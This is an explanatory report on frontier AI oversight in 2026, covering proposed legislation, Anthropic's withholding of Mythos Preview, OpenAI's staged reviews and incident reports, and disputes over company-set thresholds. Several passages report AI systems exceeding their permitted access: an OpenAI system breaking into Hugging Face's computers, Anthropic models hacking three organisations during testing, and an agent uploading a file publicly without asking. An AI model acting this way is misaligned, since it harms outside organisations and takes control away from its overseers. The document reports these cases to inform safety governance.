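Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, though emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in those 18 months, and regulators would be applying rules written for much weaker models.

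The earlier House proposals offer some detail on reporting after release. The original FRONTIER Act called for independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) describes a measure that would also require developers to report incidents. None of the 11 bills in the title had reached the House floor by mid-September.

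Testing a model before release requires enough people to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that under an earlier plan that relied on CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, the centre would need the staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. The institute also questions whether private testers are the right choice, because with only about five leading laboratories, government tests could be faster and more independent.

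The executive branch may already require some reporting. *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (AiSeek, October 2026), an item from a news aggregator, said that the White House now required AI companies to report and fix security incidents. The penalty for refusing was unclear.

### How Anthropic decided about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision about releasing Mythos Preview is unusually well documented. The company held a 24-hour review, the first of its kind, to make sure the model would not damage internal systems, then gave staff access on 24 February 2026. Over the next six weeks, tests showed how good the model was at hacking, and on 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available.

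It instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use the model only for cybersecurity. Carlini and colleagues explain that this arrangement, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available. They expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier tools for finding flaws did, but worry about the period before then. The value of the restriction therefore depends on how much of the software is fixed before other developers build similar models.

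Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision to hold the model back did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that contains its capability thresholds. The thresholds it assessed under that policy covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and AI that greatly speeds up research, but not the ability that led to the decision. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in all the areas covered.

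Part of the reason may be that the policy defines a catastrophe in terms of the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. For legal compliance, Anthropic uses a separate framework that also counts a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A large cyberattack could easily meet the legal definition but not the policy's.

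The case supports testing, since Anthropic found the ability and acted on it before the public had the model. It is much weaker evidence for thresholds written in advance, because the outcome depended on managers who were willing to do more than the thresholds required. A company under more commercial pressure could have followed the same policy and released the model.

Anthropic had to use a lot of judgement to apply the thresholds it did have. One is whether a model can "significantly help" skilled groups create new chemical or biological weapons. The company concedes that, read very literally, Mythos Preview and many other models already meet this threshold, because they make people more productive in general. It decided that the threshold meant something closer to having a world-leading expert always available, judged that the model didn't provide that, and said it would probably revise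 the wording. Another threshold is whether AI can compress two years of progress in AI research into one. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The model scored near the maximum on many of the most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on noisy trends and staff reports.

### OpenAI's reviews and public reports

In the summer of 2026, failures at OpenAI and Anthropic showed that a decision at release comes too late for some risks, because none of the failures required a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on hard problems for long periods. In limited use by staff, the model failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not caught, and OpenAI withdrew access. In July, OpenAI also disclosed that one of its AI systems had broken into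 the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had hacked three organisations during testing.

OpenAI responded in August by pausing its most advanced training and moving resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life. The most advanced training now runs without live internet access. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The company also monitors all internal uses that involve tools because the Hugging Face incident showed that isolating a model's computers was not enough on its own, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

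Several reviews find more problems than one review only if they use different methods. Suppose each of three reviews has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If all three use the same tests with the same blind spot, the chance stays at 30%. Watching what a model does when staff use it is therefore valuable, because it can reveal problems that nobody designed a test for.

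OpenAI turned the long-running model's failures into new tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. This is some of the best evidence that the practice works, because it links test scores to behaviour outside the test. However, the evidence comes from OpenAI itself and concerns known kinds of failure.

OpenAI would like to go further and write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should produce such documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an aim for now, and says they are hard to make rigorous partly because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

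In September 2026 OpenAI also began publishing reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, starting with six cases found in training or testing. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) describes a case in which an AI agent needed an online source to cite for an answer it had calculated, so it uploaded a file to the public internet without asking. The reports mostly concern tendencies rather than abilities, but they give other developers something to test for. The analyst Lian Jye Su called the scheme a step in the right direction but noted that it is internal and voluntary. Because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, the number of reports cannot show whether such behaviour is becoming more common.

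### Who sets the thresholds

Critics object that companies write their own thresholds and can loosen them when they become inconvenient. Their main example is Anthropic's policy. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. That November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the decision to drop those commitments, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

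Anthropic presents the new policy as more demanding in some respects. The old policy tied each threshold to a set of safeguards. Under the new one, the company must still say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it must also assess the overall risk and publish regular reports on it. That should make its reasoning easier to examine. But the policy also gives the company more room to decide that a risk is acceptable, which a fixed commitment to pause was supposed to prevent.

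The wider defence, as OpenAI argues it, is that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, and that shared rules would solve this. Anthropic wrote in April that it found it "alarming" that the world was heading for superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. The competition argument is a good one for binding rules but a weak defence of voluntary thresholds, since it implies that companies will relax them when competition is most intense. OpenAI's pauses show that a company will sometimes hold back despite the risk of losing ground.

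Some revisions make a policy stricter or bring it up to date. In eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI describes its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack on their own. If nobody could change the framework, it would still rest on those old assumptions. People therefore have to judge case by case whether a change loosens a threshold, and at present the company usually judges first.

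Inside OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testifying in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. This shows that the committee can slow a release, but not whether it asked for delays often enough.

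Checks by outside organisations are only beginning. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, including METR and the interpretability company Goodfire, would work inside the company to assess its models and safeguards. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors with this kind of access can judge how thoroughly a company has tried to bring out its models' abilities, while outsiders often have to take the company's word for it.

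OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also promised the White House that they will hire external auditors, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They agreed to do so by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls a month later. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.
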